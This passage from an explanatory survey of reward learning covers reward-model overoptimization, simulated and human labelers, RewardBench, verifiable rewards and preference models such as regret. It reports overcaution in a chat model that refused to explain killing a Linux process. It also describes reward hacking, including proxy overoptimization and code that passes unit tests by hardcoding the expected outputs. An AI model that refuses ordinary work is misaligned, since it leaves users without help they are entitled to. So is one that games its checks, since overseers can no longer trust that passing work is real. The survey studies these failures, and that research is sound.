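| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or about 150 answers. Further answers mostly add chances for the proxy to be wrong. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, and the gold score falls back to zero at $d \approx 7.4$.

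Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using only results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Bigger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The popular drift penalty kept the model from moving as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so the team compared its effect to stopping training early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

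The paper also explains why simple noise can't account for the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus random noise that varies as much as the gold score does. An answer that the proxy rates 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score, and the other point is luck. The gold score still rises, on average, when the proxy's score does. For it to fall, the proxy has to be wrong in a more systematic way. The team thought the main cause was that optimization produced answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

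That explanation supports collecting fresh labels during training. If developers split the same total distance into *k* rounds and train a new proxy for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of $\beta d \ln k$ in the final gold score. The team didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds.

### How true the gold score is

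One of the paper's examples illustrates the weakness of the setup. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy ranked "A sponge" highest. This is the usual solution, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100 answers, the proxy ranked one about a tornado highest, which the gold model scored at −0.34. This drop fits the overoptimization shown in the curves. But out of 30,000 answers, the proxy ranked a sentence about a pothole being a "structural vulnerability" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, a higher score than the sponge received.

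The pothole is the better answer by the rules of the experiment, though most people would disagree. One riddle doesn't affect the average curves, but it shows that the score the experiment treats as true can favor a different answer from the one a person wanted.

Gao and colleagues called the assumption of a known ground truth the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between the proxy and the labels, and distinguished it from the gap between the labels and what people intend, which they did not measure. Their example of the second gap was the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. They also warned that their results might not carry over to real labelers, because reward models tend to resemble one another.

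Later studies kept the design but changed the stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its gold score was the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred. The reinforcement learning curve fitted this score too, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score reached by optimizing against a proxy grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40 percent. The pattern held for three sizes of proxy,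 and also when the team added random errors that made a third of the labels wrong. They left testing it with human preferences to future work, as the original study had four years earlier.

### Language models as simulated labelers

Gao's team used a gold model to study one failure. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was meant as a general replacement for labelers, so that researchers without much money could develop training methods and try only the best ones on people. It used commercial language models such as GPT-4, prompted to compare pairs of answers. A thousand comparisons cost $6, against about $300 for crowdworkers.

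AlpacaFarm openly borrowed the idea of a cheap simulator from control research. The paper says that such simulators are common in reinforcement learning and robotics, and that AlpacaFarm has the same motivation but simulates human preferences instead of physical systems. This is the most direct evidence that language-model researchers adopted the scripted teacher from the older field, although they would have had the same financial reasons to invent it themselves.

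Unlike most users of scripted teachers, Dubois and colleagues checked whether conclusions from the simulator held for people. They trained models with several methods, once on simulated comparisons and once on human ones. Simulated judges evaluated the first set of models, and people evaluated the second. The comparison covered eleven systems, including some existing models. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the existing models. A researcher who used AlpacaFarm to choose a method would usually have chosen the one that worked best with human feedback.

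The check also exposed a problem with the team's first simulated labeler, GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it was much more consistent than a group of people. Models trained and judged with it showed no overoptimization, while with human labelers the models got better and then worse. A researcher relying on the single GPT-4 labeler would have concluded that it was safe to keep optimizing. The team fixed this by using 13 simulated labelers and flipping a quarter of their answers at random during training, after which the decline appeared.

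This seems to conflict with the results from Gao and colleagues, whose proxies were overoptimized even though their gold model was perfectly consistent. The most likely explanation is that noisy labels make the decline come sooner but aren't its only cause. The single GPT-4 labeler might also have produced a decline if the team had optimized further.

The more realistic simulator was worse for training a model. Human judges compared several models with an older OpenAI system. The model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43 percent of the time, slightly less than the 44 percent it won before that training. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 labeler gave 50 percent, and training on human labels gave 55 percent. A simulator that is useful for predicting how a method will behave can therefore be a poor source of training data, and vice versa.

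A correlation of 0.98 also can't reveal a mistake that both kinds of labeler make. People and simulated labelers both preferred longer answers, and choosing the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. If length impressed the judges more than it helped users, the two rankings would agree and both be wrong. The human labels also weren't independent of the researchers' judgment, since the team had hired only crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70 percent of the time.

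### A rising reward and a better model

In control research, a rising reward normally means that the agent is improving, because the reward defines improvement. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) argued that developers of language models kept making this inference after it stopped being justified. It listed the belief that "as long as reward is increasing the model is improving" among the causes of trouble, and described the supposed link between a reward model's score and later evaluations as "not proven".

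This problem is called objective mismatch, a term that comes from control. Some robots learn a model of how their surroundings respond to their actions, then use it to plan. Training makes the model's predictions as accurate as possible on average, but an accurate model isn't necessarily the most useful one for the task. A robot that has to catch a ball needs good predictions about the ball more than about the background.

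In RLHF, a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, and a better language model doesn't guarantee better results on the tests developers use to judge it. Lambert and Calandra gave the example of a Llama 2 chat model from Meta that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. They suggested that the reward model had overvalued cautious phrases and that training had therefore pushed the language model towards them.

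They also pointed out that many remedies from robotics wouldn't transfer to RLHF, which has no true reward to check against. In the robotics experiments, the environment still provides one, so when errors in a robot's learned model make it act badly, the reward falls and the researchers notice. Near the end of the paper, they allowed that the real cause might be the lack of any formal objective for human preferences.

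This paper makes the clearest argument that the ground-truth assumption persisted as a working habit after the move to language, even among people who would have rejected it if asked. But the paper reports no experiments of its own, and a developer who watches the reward rise during training may also be checking the model in other ways.

### Testing reward models on questions with right answers

Among other remedies, the paper called for better evaluation of reward models, and Lambert later led a project that provided it. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with two answers, one of which people had verified as better. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets a point if the better one scores higher, so guessing would earn 50 percent.

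Earlier researchers had tested reward models on comparisons held back from training, where disagreement among labelers limited accuracy to between 60 and 70 percent. *RewardBench* avoided that limit by choosing pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response. Nearly half of the pairs contained a correct piece of math or code and one with a mistake. On its leaderboard, the best open model scored 97 percent on reasoning but 74 percent on the older test sets.

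The benchmark therefore restored a known ground truth by leaving out most of the questions that don't have one. The safety section is a partial exception, because it scores refusals as correct for some requests and helpful answers as correct for others. This scoring treats a chosen policy about what an assistant should do as a fact to be tested.

A high score is useful to developers only if it predicts a better language model after training, and the evidence on that is mixed:

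- *RM-Bench* (2024) introduced a similar test and compared reward models by using them for best-of-*n* sampling on code and math problems. Those with higher test scores picked better answers.
- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation among the top reward models: those with higher scores on the original RewardBench led to worse results after training. The paper was presenting a rival benchmark.
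- *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared nine strong reward models whose scores on the new test ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. After reinforcement learning with each of them, the resulting language models scored between 59.5 and 60.7, in no clear relation to the test. The best result came from the reward model with the second-lowest test score.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Choosing among finished answers is almost the same task as the test, especially when the answers are right or wrong. Even in the *RewardBench 2* comparison, the reward model with the lowest test score was also the worst at best-of-*n* sampling. Reinforcement learning is a different task because it pushes the language model toward answers that the test never included. *RewardBench 2* also reports that results depend on how well the reward model matches the particular language model in training, which no fixed set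 of questions can measure. All nine trained models also ended up within about a point of each other, so there was little difference to predict.

Shin's group had found agents that scored well without learning the reward, and here reward models can similarly score well without producing a better language model. The answers used for grading were correct in both cases, but it would be a mistake to assume that matching them measured what researchers cared about.

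### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can avoid using a learned reward model when a program can check the answer. By 2023, several groups were training code-writing models on whether the generated code ran or passed unit tests, which run the code on an input and compare its output with the expected one. Lambert and Calandra described these methods as early solutions to the problem of specifying a reward.

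The approach became much more prominent over the next two years. In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, a family of open models, and named the approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The model received a fixed reward if its answer to a math problem matched the known answer, or if it followed an instruction that a program could check, and no reward otherwise. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards based only on rules that checked the final answer and the format. It avoided learned reward models at that stage partly because large-scale training tends to exploit their flaws.

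Verifiable rewards remove the gap that Gao's team measured between the proxy and the gold model. Their proxy was an imperfect copy of the gold model, and training exploited the imperfections. A language model solving math problems with a verifiable reward instead trains directly on the measure used to judge it, as the walking robot did.

As with the robot, a result can still pass the check without being what the designer intended. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts lists and tests it on three of them. A program that recognizes those three lists and returns the expected outputs passes, but it can't sort any other list. A math solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out. Designers can add more tests, as the makers of control benchmarks did, but they have to anticipate or discover the ways to cheat.

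The approach also does not extend to most of what people ask an assistant. A program can check whether a letter of condolence is under 200 words, but not whether it is kind. For the full DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek used automatic checks for reasoning problems but went back to learned reward models for the helpfulness and harmlessness of general answers. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still wrote that the later stages of language-model training typically involve a learned model of user preferences, explicit or implicit.

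Verifiable rewards therefore mostly move training to tasks with a known ground truth, and don't provide one for other tasks. They still improve training where a ground truth exists, since a check that is right 99 percent of the time is a better target than a reward model that agrees with labelers 70 percent of the time. The risk is that developers will put more effort into math and code because progress there is easier to measure than progress on advice, even if users need better advice more.

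### What researchers could not have measured otherwise

The best defense of these stand-ins is that researchers couldn't have measured overoptimization in detail without them. To test each proxy, Aouad and colleagues needed about a million gold scores, one for each of 8,192 answers to 128 prompts. Dubois and colleagues put the price of a human comparison at about 30 cents. At that price, one human judgment per answer would cost more than $300,000, and a single judgment is too unreliable to locate a peak. The formulas relating the damage to the size of the reward model and the amount of data all come from experiments with an artificial truth.

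The defense is weaker as a claim that nobody would have known about overoptimization without the stand-ins. Human comparisons had already exposed it in OpenAI's 2020 summarization work, and did so again in AlpacaFarm. People can detect overoptimization at a reasonable cost, but the stand-ins were necessary for working out how it develops as optimization increases.

They are also less reliable for deciding when to stop optimizing. If a gold model and its proxy share an error, such as overrating long answers, the gold score will keep rising while human ratings are already falling. A developer who stopped at the gold score's peak would stop too late, and would need human comparisons to find out.

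## Scripted teachers compared with people

Even when everyone accepts the programmed reward as the goal, a scripted teacher can be a poor model of the person it replaces. A person comparing two clips of a walking robot might react to a stumble, or to where the robot seems to be heading, instead of adding up rewards as the script does. Researchers first added errors to the script's answers to try to make them more realistic, and later compared scripted answers with people's.

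### Six teachers and one reward

Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around four tasks. A two-legged and a four-legged robot have to walk, and a robot arm has to press a button or sweep a puck into a hole. The teacher compares clips of 50 steps on the walking tasks and 25 steps on the arm tasks.

Six simulated teachers can answer the questions, and all of them use the same programmed reward. The table shows how each would judge two clips worth 20 and 19 points, at a stage when the walker averages 25 points per clip.

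| Teacher | Rule | Answer for clips worth 20 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the larger sum | The 20, always |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 | The 20, 73 percent of the time |
| Mistaken | Picks the larger sum, then reverses 10 percent of its answers | The 20, 90 percent of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn less than a tenth of the average, here 2.5 points | The 20, always |
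| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the sums differ by less than a tenth of the average | A tie |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10 percent less weight than the step after it | Depends on when the robot earned its points |

For the short-sighted teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65 percent of the weight.

The noisy and mistaken teachers both give wrong answers, but on different questions. An untrained walker might produce clips worth 2 and 1.5 points, and the noisy teacher would pick the better one only 62 percent of the time. Once the clips are worth 40 and 30 points, it almost never picks the wrong one. The mistaken teacher gets 10 percent of the answers wrong in both cases.

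Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method. Both learned fairly efficiently from the skipping and indifferent teachers, which, like the oracle, never pick the worse clip. The mistaken teacher often hurt learning as much as the noisy one did. PEBBLE beat the older method on most tasks, especially those with the robot arm.

On the four-legged robot, the skipping and indifferent teachers were more useful than the oracle. The oracle has to choose even when two clips are almost equal, so it probably trains the reward model on differences that hardly matter. A teacher that can rate two clips as about the same avoids this problem.

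Lee and colleagues also tried training the reward model as if 5 percent of the answers were wrong, a correction based on the 2017 allowance for random answers. The correction barely improved the walker's performance with the mistaken teacher, which gets 10 percent of answers wrong.

B-Pref also assumes a patient teacher. Some of its robot-arm experiments allow 20,000 questions in a single training run. At four seconds each, a person would need about 22 hours to answer them.

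The main limitation of scripted teachers is that all their errors distort the same true reward. If researchers asked the mistaken teacher one question a hundred times, about 90 answers would match the oracle's, so a majority vote would recover the right answer. The short-sighted teacher would repeat its error, but its answers would still depend only on the programmed reward, weighted unequally over time. A person may value a steady gait when the programmed reward measures only speed, and repeating the question would not remove that difference.

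Of the scripted teachers, the skipping teacher is most like the dog trainers in 2017, whose standards rose, because its threshold rises as the agent earns more reward. But the threshold affects only whether the teacher answers, not which clip it prefers.

### The same training with human labels

Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote B-Pref, also co-wrote *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), which tested scripted teachers against human ones. The paper questioned two assumptions behind the standard reward model: that the reward for each step depends only on the robot's current state and action, and that people give every step in a clip equal weight.

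Their alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the sum of rewards with

$$S = \sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, which can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, and $w_t$ is the step's weight, which can depend on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so $S$ is a weighted average. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on each of 99 steps, then falls on the next step and loses 10 points. With equal weights, its average is 0.89, which is higher than the average of a slower robot that earns 0.8 on every step. If the fall has three times the weight of any other step, the first robot's average drops to 0.68, below the slower robot's 0.8.

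Kim and colleagues trained agents on fixed recordings, once with human labels and once with labels from a scripted teacher. They used between 100 and 1,000 comparisons of three-second clips. The table gives average scores on the programmed task, where higher is better.

| Tasks | True reward | Standard model, scripted labels | Standard model, human labels | Preference Transformer, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, human labels |
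|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 74.7 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 49.4 |

On walking and hopping, the standard model nearly matched the true reward with scripted labels but fell well short with human labels. Testing with scripted labels alone would therefore have overstated how well it works with people.

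Most of that drop came from one of the four datasets, recordings of a one-legged hopping robot during its training. The score there fell from 62.8 with scripted labels to 11.6 with human ones. Without that dataset, the averages would be 85.2 and 79.4, a much smaller gap. The human-label scores on the hopping robot had a standard deviation of 30 across eight training runs. Eight runs would give about that average and spread if seven failed almost completely and one succeeded.

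The human labels contained enough information to teach the hopping task, since Preference Transformer scored 84.5 with them. The failure therefore came from combining these labels with a model built on wrong assumptions about them. The failure is also surprising because Shin and colleagues had shown that agents could do well on similar recordings with a constant reward, though they used a different training algorithm. A score of 11.6 suggests that the learned reward led the robot away from good behavior it could have copied.

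Kim and colleagues also found high rates of disagreement between the human and scripted teachers on all the tasks. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred a four-legged robot that had flipped over but was closer to its goal, while the human teacher preferred the one still on its feet.

The "human teachers" also wrote the paper, which argued that control tasks need expert labelers and that labels from online crowdworkers can be noisy. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the labelers' written instructions explain some of it. They were told to prefer the clip in which the hopping robot moved farther to the right, but to mark a clip down if the robot landed unsteadily. They were also told to mark down a walker that used only one leg, even if it went farther. The programmed reward covers forward speed, staying upright and effort, and has no term for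 an odd gait.

The grading still used the programmed reward. An agent that learned from these labels to move more slowly and land more steadily would please the labelers but score lower, so a lower score with human labels doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learned less of what the labelers wanted. In a separate check on the maze tasks, the authors watched pairs of results without knowing which method produced which, and more often preferred those from Preference Transformer. This check avoids the programmed reward but depends on the judgment of the people who designed the method.

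The group also taught the hopping robot to do two backflips in one jump, using 300 human comparisons. A standard reward model failed at this. To reward the second flip, a model has to keep track of the first, and the robot's position and speed at a single moment don't show how many times it has turned.

### Why the comparisons disagree

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, from the same year, reports a different pattern. Its method learns to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, without learning a reward, and trains the agent to act more like the preferred clip and less like the other. The paper uses Kim's human labels for some tasks and its own authors' labels for the others.

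They compared their method with two versions of Preference Transformer that used different algorithms to train the agent. Their own method and one version of Preference Transformer did about as well with scripted labels as with human ones. The other version did much worse with scripted labels, whereas in Kim's experiments the scripted teacher had made the standard reward model look better. Like Kim's group, they concluded that researchers shouldn't treat scripted and human labels as interchangeable.

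The paper also shows how unstable such comparisons are. Preference Transformer scored 59.7 on the hopping dataset in the paper's experiment, compared with 84.5 in the experiment by Kim's group, although both used the same labels and training algorithm. The standard deviation across the paper's five runs was 26. Some differences between human and scripted labels are smaller than the gap between these two scores.

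The maze tasks had a separate problem. In the recordings, the robot heads for a goal that changes from one episode to the next, but a bug makes the test environment always use the same goal. The policy-optimization paper reports that correcting this on one maze lowered the score of an agent trained on the true reward from 62 to 1.5, and it leaves the mazes out of its main results. Kim's group had included them, so the middle and bottom rows of the table above are not equally reliable.

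These results are also hard to square with those from 2017, when human labels on the robot tasks were at worst about half as efficient as synthetic ones. Three differences between the experiments probably matter:

- In 2017, the instructions for labelers stayed close to the programmed reward. Kim's instructions added more that the reward didn't measure.
- The 2017 agents kept producing new clips for people to judge, so labelers could correct a misleading reward during training. In 2023, the agents learned from fixed recordings and a fixed set of labels.
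- The 2017 study ran each human experiment once, so chance could have hidden a failure like that of the hopping robot.

No experiment has separated these explanations. The gap between human and scripted labels depends on the task, the labelers' instructions and the learning method, and either kind of label can work better. The results therefore don't support a simple correction, such as assuming that human labels are worth some fixed fraction of scripted ones.

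Kim and colleagues wrote that existing benchmarks with synthetic preferences "may not be enough" and called for a new one. But a year later, a scripted teacher still answered the questions in the main experiments on Choi and colleagues' new datasets.

### Judging a clip by its regret

The experiments so far show that people and scripts differ, but not what people do instead of adding up rewards. One proposal came from a group that included W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had studied human trainers in 2008. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret. If chance plays no part in what happens, a clip's regret is

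$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

$V^*$ is the highest return available from a given state. The formula compares the highest return possible at the start of the clip with the reward earned during the clip plus the highest return still possible after it.

If a vehicle loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and a clip starts when the vehicle is five steps away, the best possible return from that point is −5.

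| Clip | Partial return | Best return from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps toward the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A scripted teacher that compares sums can't tell them apart at all. The regret model puts the gap in regret into the same logistic formula:

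$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)}}$$

With a gap of 4, the chance of preferring the vehicle that approaches the goal is 98 percent.

The two models can also favor opposite clips. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost no points for a collision, while the second has the lower regret because the car is now safe.

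When chance affects the result, the full version of the model scores a decision by its average outcome, so buying a lottery ticket rates as a bad choice even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Regret resembles the advantage that MacGlashan and colleagues used to explain the dog trainers' feedback, but it compares each step with the best possible behavior instead of the learner's current behavior. The regret model therefore drops the assumption that people add up rewards, but keeps the assumption that they judge behavior against a standard that stays the same throughout training.

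### What 50 people preferred

To test the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move subtracted 1 point, or 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The researchers presented the points as dollars and told people to aim for the best financial result. After playing, each person compared between 40 and 50 pairs of short clips.

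The final dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers then tested how well each model predicted held-out answers, using the loss that RLHF normally minimizes. Giving each option a 50% chance results in a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57.

A loss of 0.62 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 54 percent, and a loss of 0.57 to about 57 percent. The regret model fits better, but both models leave a lot unexplained.

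Another test supports the main idea more directly. The researchers looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, so partial return couldn't explain why people answered some pairs differently from others. People still tended to prefer the clip in which the vehicle's prospects had improved more.

The researchers also used the human preferences to train agents. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal behavior more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The regret model's main advantage, at least on this one task, was that it needed fewer labels. The test was fair to partial return, since the researchers had collected extra clips specifically to help that model. Without those clips, it did worse than an agent that moved at random.

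This study is better evidence about people than *Preference Transformer* in one respect, because its labelers weren't the authors. But the researchers removed anyone who scored poorly on questions about the game or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. They had also taught everyone the true reward, which they needed to know to calculate regret. Like the 2017 experiments, the study tests how people apply a goal they were given. It can't show whether people's own goals take the form of a reward function.

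### A perfect teacher can withhold information

Knox and colleagues also proved that partial return can fail to identify the goal, even with unlimited comparisons. One of their proofs applies to a teacher that never makes mistakes, which is how a scripted teacher normally works.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning some other amount. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 points on average and the agent should take it. If the win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse. In both cases, the scripted teacher ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing third. The agent therefore can't tell from the teacher's answers whether the win is worth 11 or 9, or whether it should gamble.

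A Bradley-Terry teacher doesn't have this problem in principle, because its error rate shows how large the gaps are. A noiseless teacher that uses regret doesn't have it either, because it prefers both outcomes of the gamble to the safe option when the gamble is worth taking, and the safe option to both when it isn't.

B-Pref found that wrong answers hurt learning when labels are limited, but removing all error can also remove information. Which effect matters more depends on the task, and a robot that moves predictably may never face a choice like this gamble.

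### Why the wrong model often works

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why methods that assume people add up rewards succeed even if people don't. The explanation partly defends the standard practice.

Suppose people judge by regret, but a developer fits the standard model to their answers. In the five-step example, the two steps away from the goal had a total regret of 4, or 2 each. The developer's model will therefore learn a score of 0 for each step toward the goal and −2 for each step away. The developer believes these scores are the reward, but the true reward is −1 for every step in either direction.

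The mistake does no harm here. Under the learned scores, the best possible total is 0, and the vehicle can get it only by never stepping away from the goal. That is also the best behavior under the true reward. The 2023 paper proves that this holds in general if the best action in every state scores exactly 0.

The learned scores can even be easier to train on than the true reward. With the true reward, a vehicle has to discover that the shorter route is better because it loses fewer points in total, whereas the learned scores penalize each wrong step immediately. Researchers call a reward that gives useful guidance along the way a shaped reward. In simulations on 100 small tasks, agents trained faster on the learned scores.

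The condition that the best action scores 0 can fail, however, because comparisons between equally long clips can't determine the zero point of the scores. Suppose the model learns scores that are 1.5 too high. A step toward the goal then scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The vehicle can move forward and back forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, and earn more than it would by reaching the goal and ending the episode. If the scores are too low, an agent may instead end an episode when it should continue.

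Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2017 by making every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this practice may be common partly because the partial-return model performs so badly without it. As another remedy, they propose including clips that continue after the episode ends, with every extra step worth 0. In their tests, this moved the best scores closer to 0, although not all the way.

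The researchers also compared two ways of using the learned scores across 1,080 training runs. One treated the scores as a reward, which is the usual mistake, and the other chose the action with the highest score. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which method would do better by checking whether the agent could gain points by moving in a loop.

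This is good evidence that the wrong model often does little damage, but it comes from small grid tasks in which a program following the regret model generated all the preferences. The defense of the standard method therefore also relied on a scripted teacher, though one with a more plausible rule. The paper warns against concluding that partial return is safe to use, because the learned scores often gave agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

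The argument also applies to language models. Developers usually train a chatbot on one answer at a time and ignore the later turns of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the reward model's score measures only the immediate value of an answer. If the score instead measures how far the answer falls short of the best possible one, it already includes the effect on later turns, so the chatbot can choose the answer with the highest score. The code is the same under both readings, but the second is true only if labelers take later turns into account, and neither paper tested this on people who label chatbot answers.

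### Training people to fit the model

Developers could try to get people to follow a given formula instead of finding one that already fits them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game. They wanted to change how people used the game's reward to compare clips, without changing the reward itself.

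In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's partial return next to it, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the first two groups to use these numbers. Their answers still fitted the model based on the number they saw better than the control group's did, and the learned rewards improved. Developers couldn't do this in practice because they would need to know the true reward, but the experiment shows that the way people answer isn't fixed.

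The second experiment tested training that could work in practice. The researchers taught people to calculate partial return or regret, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked for 50 comparisons without showing any numbers. Each group had ten people. Both kinds of training made answers fit the intended model better. The regret training also led to better learned rewards, but the partial-return training led to comparatively poor ones, even though people had followed it.

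That last result shows that when labelers match a model more closely, the model predicts their answers better, but those answers don't necessarily become more useful for learning the goal. A developer who looked only at how well the reward model predicted labels would have counted both kinds of training as successes.

The researchers then taught people in the delivery game and tested them in a new one, with a spaceship and different rewards. People trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret showed no significant change compared with the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret, which is harder to calculate, left people too tired to apply it to an unfamiliar game. Those people also reported more trouble concentrating. Transfer between tasks matters because RLHF is most useful when nobody can write down the reward, so developers would have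 to train labelers on one task and use them on another.

A third approach changed only the wording of the question. It pushed people's answers toward the intended model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

The 2017 researchers had already done something similar, though they did not describe it as training. They told people to judge only what happens in a clip, which directs them toward partial return. If wording and training can change how people answer, some of the agreement between humans and the synthetic oracle in 2017 may have come from these instructions.

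In the April 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still call partial return the most common preference model, although they report that regret fits human preferences better. They explain that partial return remains attractive because learning a reward with it is simpler and much research already builds on it.

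## Labelers of language-model answers

The people in the delivery-game studies learned the true reward before they compared any clips. Nobody can teach a labeler the true reward of a summary or a piece of advice, so researchers who trained language models checked labelers' judgments against other people's judgments, the only standard they had.

### How often people agree

OpenAI's three language-model papers each measured agreement: Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022.

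| Year | Who judged the same outputs | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | An author and a labeler | Best of four happy continuations | 44% |
| 2019 | An author and a labeler | Best of four Reddit summaries | 38% |
| 2020 | A researcher and a labeler | Better of two summaries | 77% |
| 2020 | Two researchers | Better of two summaries | 73% |
| 2022 | Two labelers who supplied training data | Answers to instructions | 73% |
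| 2022 | Two labelers who supplied none | Answers to instructions | 77% |

The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because labelers that year picked the best of four answers, where guessing gives 25 percent agreement instead of the 50 percent it gives on a choice between two. In 2020, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, so the labelers could hardly have done better.

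Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the choice. According to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the researchers on the 2020 project agreed about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80 percent of the time when a human had written one summary and a weaker model the other. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time. Some of the initial disagreement probably came from details that one of them had missed, although people also give way to each other in a discussion.

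An agreement rate doesn't show why people differ. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and two labelers each find it with probability $p$, independently of each other. They then agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 73 percent when $p$ is 0.84. On this reading, each labeler makes a mistake 16 percent of the time. But the rate would also be 73 percent if nobody ever made a mistake, 84 percent of labelers had one taste and 16 percent had the opposite taste. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as random error around a single score.

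Developers made labels more consistent by choosing and instructing the labelers. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2022 team's screening procedure favored people who agreed with the researchers. Lambert writes that companies now buy comparisons from vendors, with long instruction documents that set priorities and cover unusual cases. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches.

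In practice, a "correct" label is one that follows the instructions as the developer understands them. But instructions cover only the faults someone thought to list. Lambert notes that labelers tend to favor long answers, certain formatting and answers whose opening words appeal to them. If all labelers share such a habit, they agree with each other more often.

High agreement can also come from choosing easy questions. *The Impact of Preference Agreement* warns that maximizing agreement may leave comparisons from which a model can learn only superficial lessons. For example, everyone will prefer an answer in the user's language to one in the wrong language, but a model that already uses the right language learns nothing from that comparison.

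The best argument for imperfect labels is that training on them worked. InstructGPT models won most comparisons with GPT-3 and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on a standard test of common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, their answers included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Random labeling mistakes evidently didn't prevent training from working, but labelers also differ from a scripted teacher in ways that more labels can't average out.

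### One score for people who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyzed "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a labeler's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeler is. They proved that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the others.

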